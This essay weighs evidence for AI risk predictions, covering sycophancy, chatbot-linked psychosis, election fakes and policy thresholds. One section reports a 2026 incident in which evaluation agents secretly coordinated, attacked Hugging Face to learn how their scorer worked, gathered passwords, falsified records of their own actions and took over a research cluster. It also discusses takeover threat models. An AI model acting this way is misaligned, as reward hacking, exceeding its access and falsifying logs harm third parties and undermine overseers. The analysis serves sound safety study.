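*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier work had not fully traced this path from the comparisons to the chatbot's behaviour. It derives a condition, summarised in *Rater State Bias*, under which this training increases agreement: among the replies the chatbot would have given beforehand, the agreeing ones tend to score higher. The same training would reduce sycophancy if raters consistently penalised false agreement, so the outcome also depends on the raters.

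Evidence from finished models supports the prediction, but preference training is not the only cause of sycophancy. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy tended to increase with model size. They also found that models were about as sycophantic before RLHF as after it, possibly because the models had learned from human writing in which people often agree with each other. The GPT-4o update fits the mechanism, although it included other changes besides the new training signal from users' ratings.

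This prediction has better support than Østergaard's because researchers have tested several of its links separately. Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments that measured how sycophancy affects people in ordinary quarrels.

### Agents that attacked a company to learn how a test was scored

Sycophancy fits a more general prediction that a system trained to maximise a measure of success will exploit the gap between that measure and what its designers wanted. This is called reward hacking. About a decade ago, OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by repeatedly hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Steve Omohundro in 2008, and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, predicted that a capable agent with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and access, because these help with most goals.

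An incident in July 2026 tested both predictions. OpenAI was running an evaluation in which each AI agent had to break into a piece of practice software in a specified way and retrieve some data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later sent investigators to OpenAI. Their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

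The investigators judged that the agents' attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents had already found a shortcut to the answers, but they had read a paper about the evaluation and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

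OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a slightly different account. It describes agents looking up solutions online as "a primary driver" of the incident, but also reports that many agents kept going because of what they believed about the scorer. Acting on either motive is a form of reward hacking.

Unsolved tasks appear to have triggered the incident. Before it, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), and those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed on their message board. Many tasks may have been impossible, and an agent can score well on an impossible task only by cheating. OpenAI also found that, during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents had increasingly probed for hidden files and scoring code and had been rewarded for it.

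The simplest version of the theory, in which each agent cares only about its own score, did not predict everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the group useful information. OpenAI thinks the communication came from training in which it had taught agents to work together.

The judgment about motive is less certain than that the attack happened. It relies on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what produced their behaviour. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had AI agents read most of the material. The agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

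### What the attack implies about loss of control

Some researchers predict that AI systems will eventually escape human control for good. For that to happen, agents would have to go beyond cheating and acquire power people did not intend them to have, hide this from the people who could stop them, and keep the power when people tried to take it back.

The attack is strong evidence that agents can cross boundaries they recognise. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and more than 90% of those already active on the message board joined in anyway. They also gathered passwords and access during the attack, much as Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted.

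It is weaker evidence about concealment. The agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. But all the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests, and whenever the agents explained why they wanted to alter records, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

The attack did not show that agents can keep power against human opposition. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that they never copied themselves out of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI did not stop the evaluation until 19 July, after the agents had gained control of one of its own research clusters. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances.

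Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames the incident on how people managed the agents, and OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards. This does not count against the prediction, which concerns what agents do when controls are weak enough to allow it. But the same models might have done no damage in a better-run test.

A rough calculation shows that the attack supports a narrow claim more strongly than a broad one. Suppose someone is 50% confident that capable agents will break rules to exploit their scoring. If she thinks an attack like this was 90% likely to have happened by now if she is right and 10% likely if she is wrong, the attack raises her confidence to 90%. Suppose she also thinks there is a 10% chance that humans will permanently lose control of AI. Agents that cheat but would never go further could easily have carried out the same attack,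 so it might have been 90% likely if that claim is true and 60% likely if it is false. Her confidence in that claim then rises only to about 14%.

### The election fakes of 2024

Other predictions have been less accurate. As generative AI improved, many commentators expected fake videos and recordings to swing the 2024 elections. They reasoned that AI had made convincing fakes cheap to make, so there would be more of them, more voters would believe them, and some would change their votes. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years.

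Researchers found far fewer influential fakes than this implied. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 16 AI fakes that went viral during the UK general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the American presidential election. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year.

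The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections and found no intent to deceive in half. They argued that the content in most of the deceptive cases would have been easy to make without AI.

Simon, Altay and Mercier had predicted something like this in *Misinformation reloaded?* in October 2023. They argued that a shortage of false stories had never limited their influence, because most people see little misinformation and those who see a lot of it usually go looking for it. Fakes did become cheaper to make, as the alarming forecast predicted, but that forecast also depended on the later steps following.

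These studies are good evidence against a very large number of fakes, but they can't rule out a small effect on votes. They counted only the fakes that somebody had recognised, and nobody measured how many votes each one changed. If fakes had reached a tenth of voters in an American state and persuaded one in a hundred of those to switch candidates, the margin would have moved by 0.2 percentage points. No study would have detected that shift, but it would not have reversed the result even in Wisconsin, where the 2024 margin was a little under one point.

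### Gradual disempowerment

Some theories make predictions that nobody can yet check. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling or escaping. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people, for example as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in others, as when companies that depend on AI use their profits to lobby for weaker rules. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of control could become irreversible.

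Nobody has measured such a loss, but this is very weak evidence against the theory, because it predicts a large effect only after AI has replaced much more human work than it has so far.

A fall in the share of national income that goes to workers would not distinguish the theory from ordinary automation in a society where people keep control through voting and ownership. A better test would be whether institutions become less responsive to people as the institutions need people less. Suppose AI replaced much of the workforce in some countries and little in others. The theory would gain support if governments in the first group began to ignore public opinion more than those in the second, with no change in anyone's legal rights. If workers' share of income fell from 60% to 40% and governments followed public opinion as closely as before, that would count against the theory. Researchers would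 need to start measuring responsiveness now to have a baseline.

One link has already been partly tested in countries whose governments rely on oil revenue instead of taxes. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, as the theory would predict. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of the oil revenue from foreign companies.

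The main disagreement is whether legal rights can survive without economic bargaining power. Pensioners do little paid work but have great political influence because they vote, which suggests that rights can survive without it. A defender of the theory could reply that pensioners vote in countries that still depend on workers, and that nobody has seen what happens to voting rights when a state needs almost no one.

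### The sceptics and their critics

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to putting any number on outcomes such as human extinction from AI. It argues that a probability can come from past frequencies, a well-tested theory or personal judgment. Extinction from AI has no past frequency and no well-tested theory, so forecasters have only their judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) gave 0.38%.

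A good record on ordinary questions also says little about skill with very small probabilities. Tournaments commonly score a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, a forecaster who answers q loses on average an extra

(q − p)².

Under squared-error scoring, a forecaster who answers 1% when the true probability is 1 in 10,000 has overstated the risk a hundredfold, but the penalty is only about 0.0001. The penalty for answering 60% when the true probability is 70% is about a hundred times as large. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every small risk and still rank among the best.

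Scott Alexander, who carried out the survey of AI psychosis, has defended probabilities of this kind. He argues that people can give useful estimates for events with no close precedent, and that anyone deciding how much to spend on a risk has to judge how likely it is, even if they refuse to give a number. This is a good reason to make estimates, but 3% is still a judgment rather than a measurement.

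Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is dangerous in some ways and that people will misuse it, but they argue in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks earlier technologies are a poor guide because AI develops abilities that surprise even its developers. If he is right, reassuring precedents are less trustworthy, but precise forecasts of disaster are also harder to defend.

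The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the evidence for existential risk from AI is much weaker than proponents of that risk suppose. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he examines the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far surpass humans. He objects that good ideas become harder to find over time and that a single slow step can hold up the whole process. He concludes that such an extraordinary claim needs far more support than it has received. A possible reply is that growth would not have to continue for long to be dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on a sudden leap in ability.

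In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), Thorstad criticises attempts to prove mathematically that AI agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad argues that even if some power is useful for most goals, it does not follow that agents will seek enough to disempower humanity. The Hugging Face attack makes it harder to doubt that agents seek power at all, since the agents involved took passwords and gained unauthorised access without anyone telling them to. It is much weaker evidence that agents would take control of a society.

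### Why remembered predictions mislead

People remember predictions that came true, and few outlets write about the ones that didn't. Dolan's article ran under a headline that a scientist had predicted AI-induced delusions and that "it appears he was right". After the summer's incidents, the Institute for Security and Technology published an analysis titled *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

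Suppose 100 commentators each make one prediction about AI, and each prediction has an independent 5% chance of coming true by luck. There is a 99% chance that at least one will come true, and about five probably will. If newspapers write only about those five, their readers will think the commentators have remarkable foresight. To judge a method of prediction, we need to know how many forecasts it produced, including the failures.

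A successful prediction can also attract reports that confirm it. After Østergaard published his editorial, users, relatives and journalists wrote to him about similar cases. He was the obvious person to tell, and people with harmless experiences of chatbots had no reason to write, so he would have received many confirming stories even if such cases were extremely rare.

Sceptics can be just as selective if they cite the election fakes as evidence that warnings about AI are exaggerated but leave out the cautious forecasts that failed. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

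We know about those misses because the tournament recorded every forecast in advance. When its organisers later checked the short-term questions, they found no clear relationship between people's accuracy and how much long-term risk they expected from AI.

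## Judging one claim from all the evidence: chatbots and psychosis

Researchers have studied Østergaard's 2023 warning through tests, case reports, health records and surveys, and they still disagree about whether chatbots cause psychosis. Part of the trouble is that the question combines three claims:

- Chatbots worsen psychosis in people who already have it.
- They trigger it, or bring it on sooner, in people with a vulnerability such as a family history, drug use or early symptoms.
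- They cause it in people who had no such vulnerability and would otherwise have stayed well.

The popular term "AI psychosis" covers all three. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which describes the cases without implying a cause.

### How many cases coincidence would produce

Pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64, most of them European, give an incidence of 26.6 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year. If the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in October 2025 fall ill at that rate,

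800,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 213,000

of them will develop a psychotic disorder each year even if ChatGPT harms nobody. The 95% confidence interval for the incidence gives a range of about 176,000 to 254,000. The true number could lie outside it, because rates vary widely between places and ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of adults.

Many of these people will have used the chatbot heavily. If one user in ten opens it several times a day, about 21,000 such users will become psychotic each year by coincidence. The Human Line Project, a group that collects accounts of harm from chatbots, has documented almost 300 cases of people who became convinced of outlandish beliefs, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). Far more cases than that could occur by coincidence alone, so the number of known cases is very weak evidence that chatbots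 cause psychosis.

It is also weak evidence that they don't. If ChatGPT caused psychosis in one user in 100,000 each year, the strict rate from Alexander's survey, it would add 8,000 cases to the 213,000, a rise of about 4% that nobody could notice without counting carefully.

### Masley's base-rate argument

The blogger Andy Masley made a similar argument in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense* (2025), when news stories were reporting that thousands of people believed ChatGPT was God. From the share of people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder who have religious delusions, he estimated that 1 person in 444 is highly prone to them. At that rate, about 2.25 million of the one billion people using chatbots every week would be highly prone. He assumed that 10,000 users believed a chatbot was God, which is 1 in 100,000 of all users and about 1 in 225 of those highly prone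 to religious delusions.

He calls these very rough guesses, but his main point would hold even if they were far off. Any product with a billion users will have thousands who are deluded about it. He also has an explanation for the cluster of stories in April and May 2025. ChatGPT's user numbers doubled around that time, so the number of deluded users should have doubled too.

Masley is right that the stories alone do not establish an effect. But his calculation can't show how many of the 10,000 would have been deluded without a chatbot. Even if all of them belonged to the prone group, a chatbot could still have made them worse, so his argument doesn't settle the first two claims.

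Masley also thinks users have to push ChatGPT hard to make it write anything crazy, so those who succeed must already be detached from reality. The woman in the San Francisco case did push it, encouraging it to use "magical realism energy" to "unlock" her brother, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. But Shen and colleagues got poor replies from every version they tested, using only single messages and without pushing.

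### Time order and reverse causation

Coincidence could account for the number of cases, so evidence of a cause has to come from their pattern. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal: strength, consistency, specificity, time order, dose, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. He did not intend them as a checklist and thought none could settle the question alone.

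A cause has to come before its effect, but it is often unclear whether the chatbot use or the psychosis came first. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported the San Francisco case, describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers during manic episodes. He explains that the showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause, and that heavy chatbot use may be a similar sign. If so, the illness leads to the chatbot use, which is called reverse causation.

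The date of diagnosis doesn't establish whether the chatbot use or the illness came first, because milder symptoms often precede a psychotic illness by months or years. Someone who began talking to ChatGPT all night in March and was diagnosed in June may already have been unwell in January.

Both directions can also operate in the same person. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to intensive chatbot use, which then makes the condition worse. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models false beliefs as being amplified in both directions between user and chatbot. If so, finding that a patient was ill before the chatbot use would rule out the third claim for that patient but not the first claim.

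Health records suggest that a psychiatric problem usually came first. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis a chatbot had apparently worsened, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital. The count of three previously healthy patients in whom a chatbot seemed to set off new symptoms is uncertain, because the raters in the study by Bergson and colleagues agreed on the chatbot's role 83% of the time. That rate implies disagreement about four or five of the 28 patients.

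### Strength and dose

Bradford Hill gave weight to strong associations because a hidden third factor is less likely to produce them. The best figures for chatbots come from Buck and Maheux's *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026). They analysed survey responses from 952 Americans aged 18 to 25, 28% of whom scored at elevated risk of psychosis on a screening questionnaire.

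The elevated-risk group was no more likely than the rest to have ever used generative AI. But among people who had used it, 22% of the elevated-risk group did so several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. The odds ratio is 2.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 3.8. This is a moderate association, much weaker than that between smoking and lung cancer.

We would expect heavier chatbot users to have more symptoms if chatbots cause the symptoms, but also if illness drives chatbot use. The pattern therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between these two explanations, even though it might look like a dose effect.

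In their abstract, Buck and Maheux list longer use among the differences between the groups, but their results show no significant difference in session length. About 13% of the elevated-risk group and 10% of the others typically spent more than half an hour per session. This null result is weak evidence about very long conversations, because the confidence interval includes a doubling of the odds and the question didn't distinguish forty minutes from all night.

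### The cluster of cases after GPT-4o

Growth in the number of users could by itself explain why 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Suppose ChatGPT averaged 100 million weekly users during the 17 months of records before the release and 600 million during the 23 months after it. If the risk per user never changed, the expected share of cases after the release would be

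(600 × 23) / (600 × 23 + 100 × 17) = 89%,

or about 25 of the 28.

Awareness of such cases also grew. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin says in Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă* that press reports about them began to appear in April 2025. Clinicians who had read these reports would have been more likely to ask patients about chatbots and record the answers.

Better evidence would come from comparing case rates before and after a less sycophantic model replaces a more sycophantic one. If sycophancy causes the harm, cases per user should fall, while growing awareness should raise the recorded rate. The comparison should be possible, because Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was more likely than GPT-4o to challenge delusional premises.

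### Consistency, and evidence that shares a source

An association is more convincing when different researchers find it in different places by different methods. Publications about AI psychosis agree on a lot, but many of them draw on the same cases. Morrin based a review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* on 20 press reports, according to Știrile ProTV. Olisaeloka and colleagues retell both the San Francisco case and the Danish study. The San Francisco case appears several times in this literature, but all of those accounts describe the same patient.

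Counting her more than once would badly distort a calculation. A report with a likelihood ratio of 3 triples the odds of the claim, and two independent reports of that kind multiply the odds by 9. If the second report only repeats the first, the two together still only triple the odds. A reader who mistook ten retellings of one report for ten independent reports would multiply the odds by 59,049 instead of 3.

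Often the overlap is partial, for example when several journalists find families through the same support group. If the errors in any two of k reports have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent reports. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 press reports would be worth about two.

Studies of different patients can also share a weakness. The Danish and Vanderbilt records cover different people in different countries, so they are good evidence that clinicians see chatbots involved when psychosis gets worse. But neither study had a comparison group, and both would have found such cases even if the illness drove the chatbot use, so their agreement is not evidence against reverse causation.

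### Symptoms, mechanism and missing patients

Bradford Hill thought an association more convincing when the suspected cause is linked to one particular outcome. Au Yeung and colleagues report that delusions dominate the known cases, more often grandiose than paranoid, while hallucinations and disorganised thinking are rare. If chatbots were present only by coincidence, the cases should show the usual mix of psychotic symptoms, including many people who hear voices, whereas a chatbot that endorses beliefs should mainly affect beliefs. The pattern is some evidence against pure coincidence, but selection weakens it, because chat transcripts record what people believe and seldom what they hear.

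A chatbot that agrees too readily could plausibly make a user confident of something false. Suppose a user gives a 1% chance to the idea that she has discovered a hidden code, and treats each agreement from the chatbot as twice as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. Ten agreements multiply her odds by 1,024 and raise her belief to 91%. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its agreement is no evidence that she is right. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* develops a formal model in which sycophancy can mislead even a perfectly rational user. The model does not cover the step from confidence in a false belief to psychosis.

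John Torous, the Boston psychiatrist who never saw the expected wave of patients, says in the Harvard Gazette that staying up all night and withdrawing from other people can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. A chatbot that kept such a person awake could therefore contribute to psychosis even if it never endorsed a delusion.

A causal claim should also fit other known facts. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that if chatbots could induce psychosis from nothing, clinics might be expected to see far more cases. The lack of such a rise is good evidence against a common effect but not against a rare one. Suppose a clinic normally sees 500 new patients with psychosis a year, in an area where half of adults use chatbots. If chatbots caused psychosis in one user in 10,000 a year, the clinic would see about 95 more patients, too many to put down to chance. At one user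 in 100,000, it would see nine or ten more, too few to notice.

### Experiments and analogies

Nobody has randomly assigned people at risk of psychosis to a sycophantic chatbot, and it would be wrong to do so. Pierre and colleagues described a patient in San Francisco whose relapse is the closest thing to a single-patient experiment, but her medication had also changed. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy concerned only ordinary quarrels.

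Analogies can support either side. Some people have delusions about radio and television, but psychiatrists do not conclude that broadcasts cause psychosis. Torous thinks chatbots are different because they reply. A closer comparison may be folie à deux, a rare condition in which two people come to share and reinforce a delusion. Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist, makes this comparison in Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, based on 12 inpatients whose psychosis he believes chatbots had made worse.

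Sakata says that AI "isn't causing psychosis" because the people affected already have vulnerabilities, but also compares AI to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer without giving it to every smoker. By that standard, AI would be a cause of psychosis. Much of the public disagreement is about whether "cause" means the only cause or one of several.

### What the clinicians disagree about

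Østergaard's comments on his 2023 warning show that he is confident chatbots can cause delusions. Torous is comfortable saying that chatbots very rarely set off psychosis in someone with no history of it. He thinks they more commonly amplify existing symptoms, help to write a delusional story or become the subject of one. Julia Sheffield, of the Vanderbilt study, told Psychiatric News there is evidence that chatbots could worsen psychosis in people at high risk or in its early stages. She thinks these people are especially vulnerable because they are trying to make sense of confusing experiences and are "hungry for answers".

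These positions are largely compatible, because Østergaard's claim is about what can happen, Torous's is about how often it happens, and Sheffield's is about whom it happens to. The sharpest remaining disagreement is over whom it happens to. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says nobody knows for sure.

University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* reports that Taylor, who treats people with psychosis, had not yet seen a patient whose trigger involved a chatbot. He had only recently started asking about chatbot use, and the patients he asked already had a diagnosis, so he could easily have missed a trigger from earlier in their illness.

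### A verdict on each claim

Rough probabilities make the grading of the claims explicit. They are judgements, and another careful reader could reasonably put them ten or twenty percentage points higher or lower.

| Claim | Judgement | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots worsen psychosis in some people who already have it | Very likely | 90% |
| They trigger or hasten it in some vulnerable people | Likely | 70% |
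| They cause it in at least 1 in 100,000 people a year who use them and have no known vulnerability | Unproven | 15% |

The first claim has support from several sources that are at least partly independent. Clinicians in two countries recorded such cases, and chatbots often responded badly to psychotic messages in tests. The London transcript that Shah and Morrin published also shows ChatGPT discouraging a manic patient from taking his medication. The main doubt is that all these patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot. The claim is also only about some patients, not the average patient. The Danish notes described almost as many people who used chatbots constructively as people whom chatbots may have harmed.

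The case for the second claim depends more on mechanism. Sleep loss can bring on an episode in predisposed people, and some people stay up all night using chatbots. But early illness also causes sleeplessness and intense new interests, so reverse causation is hardest to rule out in these patients.

For the third claim, the direct evidence consists of three Vanderbilt patients, six people whom Alexander's readers described, and scattered press reports. Any of these people could have had an unknown vulnerability. The claim also can't be tested if sceptics treat the psychosis itself as proof of vulnerability, so researchers would need to define vulnerability in advance, for example as a psychiatric history, a close relative with psychosis or recent drug use. A much higher rate, such as 1 in 10,000 users a year, seems less than 5% likely, because clinics would probably have noticed.

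### Studies that would change the verdict

Linking chat logs to health records would help most in establishing the order of events. Sarma's group is inviting psychiatric patients at UCSF to share their logs, which it will compare with what it knows about their mental health. This could show whether a delusion appeared before the chatbot first endorsed it. But everyone in that study is a patient, so it can't show how many people have similar conversations and stay well. A stronger design would match each new patient with several similar users who did not become ill, then compare both groups' logs from well before the patient's first recorded symptoms. If chatbots endorsed strange ideas no more often in the patients' logs than in the other users', the second and third claims would both become less likely.

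Researchers could also compare how often people become ill before and after a major model change. Detecting a 4% change in the number of new cases of psychosis with 80% power requires about 11,000 new cases in each period. That is roughly how many occur in a year among 41 million people, and it would be enough only if all of them used the chatbot. Relapses are much more common. If 30% of patients with an established illness normally relapse within a year, about 3,800 patients in each period would be enough to detect a rise to 33%. The first claim is therefore much easier to test than the third.

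A before-and-after comparison still could not separate the effect of the new model from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Developers could avoid this problem by randomising a safeguard, such as the prompts to take breaks or go to sleep that Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest. If a company gave these prompts to a random half of its heaviest night-time users first, and fewer users in that half than in the other later showed signs of mania, that would be strong evidence that long nights with a chatbot contribute to the illness. If the prompts reduced night-time use but signs of mania remained equally common in both groups, reverse causation would become the better explanation.

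## How much evidence each kind of action should require

Developers and regulators have to decide what to do about chatbots and psychosis before anyone finishes those studies. Their decision should depend on how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Most people who buy fire insurance think their house probably won't burn down this year, but they buy it because a fire would cost them far more than the premium.

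### The action threshold

Suppose an action costs C whether or not a harm is real, and averts a loss of L if it is real. If the harm has probability p, acting averts an expected loss of p × L. This exceeds the cost when

p > C / L.

If acting costs 1 and averts a loss of 50, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%.

The maker of the video app could, for example, stop playing the next video automatically after midnight. Suppose this would do 1 unit of harm, through annoyed users and lost revenue, and would prevent 50 units if the app shortens people's sleep. The critic whose belief fell from 60% to 14% after a strong null result should still favour the change, because 14% of 50 is 7, which is more than 1. If a ban would do 20 units of harm to prevent the same 50, she would need to be at least 40% confident to support it, so she should oppose it.

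L covers only the loss that the action would avert. If one user in ten heeds a warning, the warning averts 5 of the 50, and if C is 1, its threshold is 20%. C includes the benefits people lose as well as the money they spend. The civil courts' standard, a probability above 50%, is meant for deciding who pays for past harm. A regulator who applied it to the midnight change would wait until the harm was 25 times as likely as it needs to be to justify the change.

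### Waiting for better evidence

Regulators can also study a harm before deciding whether to act. Suppose a study costs 0.1 and takes a year to establish whether the harm is real, and that 5 of the 50 units of loss would occur during that year. Suppose also that the action costs 1 in total, with 0.2 falling in the first year, and that reversing it at the end of that year would save the remaining 0.8.

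| Choice | Expected cost | If p is 1% | If p is 10% | If p is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50p | 0.50 | 5.00 | 45.00 |
| Study first, then act if the harm is real | 0.1 + 6p | 0.16 | 0.70 | 5.50 |
| Act during the study, then continue if the harm is real | 0.3 + 0.8p | 0.31 | 0.38 | 1.02 |
| Act permanently | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An action needs less evidence if it can be undone. If the action were irreversible, studying first would be best for any probability between about 0.2% and 15%. Being able to reverse it lowers the threshold for acting from 15% to about 4%. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, but a developer that has released a model for anyone to download can't take it back.

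Waiting for a study is also less attractive when more of the harm would happen during it. If 20 of the 50 units would occur in that time, even an irreversible action would be worth taking at a probability above about 4%. A study is worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision. The trial of treatments for bleeding veins had so little statistical power that a null result should not have changed anyone's mind.

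### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

As L grows, the threshold falls towards zero. If the loss is 10 billion, the rule favours spending 1 to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of it. In a 2009 dialogue, Nick Bostrom imagined an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

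The rule fails here partly because nobody can tell a probability of one in a billion from one in a trillion, although the expected loss differs a thousandfold. An action may also have its own tiny chance of causing the catastrophe. For example, a law that slowed careful developers might let a careless one overtake them. With probabilities this small, nobody can tell whether the action would raise or lower the risk overall.

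Multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss can seem to justify almost any action, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. Requiring independent support for the links in the argument before multiplying is a better safeguard than ignoring every probability below some cut-off. A cut-off could exclude a thousand independent risks of 1 in 100,000, which add up to about 1%. The 2022 forecasts of extinction from AI, 3% and 0.38%, are not tiny in this sense, but they rest on judgement, which is a good reason to spend money on testing the links.

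### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most powerful models write and follow safety plans. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it, writing that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind the bill addressed, such as mass casualties. Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* as examples of a standard they consider too high.

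The letter was right that nobody had recorded such harm, but that was very weak evidence against a theory that predicts mass casualties only from models more capable than those of 2024. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, points out that everyone hopes never to have direct evidence of such harm. Even Newsom, whom it quotes, said that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public.

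People have made similar arguments about hidden harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who called AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" because there wasn't "massive evidence" of it. Rejected job applicants can't see the scores that hiring software gives them, so little evidence would reach the public whether or not the software discriminated.

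Casper and colleagues compare the letter to earlier calls for delay. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues argue that industries have repeatedly used such language to delay regulation long after it was needed.

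These cases show that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is always wrong. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964, a year before the doctor's testimony, that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Congress therefore had strong evidence about tobacco, whereas nobody had yet seen an AI system cause mass casualties. Such histories also tend to leave out false alarms.

More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning the release of a certain model. Process rules govern how they do it, for example by making them register models, document tests and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the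 missing evidence and usually cost much less.

Their opponents agree with much of this. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policy. They also called for testing, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues object that the paper left the regulators' role unclear. Under later, more specific proposals from supporters of evidence-based policy, governments would encourage testing before release, make large companies publish their safety practices, track harm after release and protect outside researchers from bans and lawsuits.

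The remaining dispute is mainly about restrictions. One compromise is an if-then commitment, in which a company or government decides in advance that a model with a certain dangerous ability must have certain safeguards. Someone who doubts that models will ever help amateurs make biological weapons can accept such a rule, because it would impose little burden if she is right. An article in Transformer proposes requiring companies to adopt these commitments but letting them choose the details for now, since nobody yet knows which abilities to test for or how.

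An if-then rule works only if its test can detect the dangerous ability. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory could not rule out that the models had doubled the novices' success, so a rule that required a significant result would not have been triggered even if the models had that effect. Such rules also suit sudden dangers better than diffuse harms, which may never produce a single finding that triggers them.

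### The case against precaution

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full proof should not delay action against a serious threat. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the principle give no guidance, because acting can also cause serious harm. Delaying a safer car or a useful medicine leads to deaths, although nobody can identify who would have survived.

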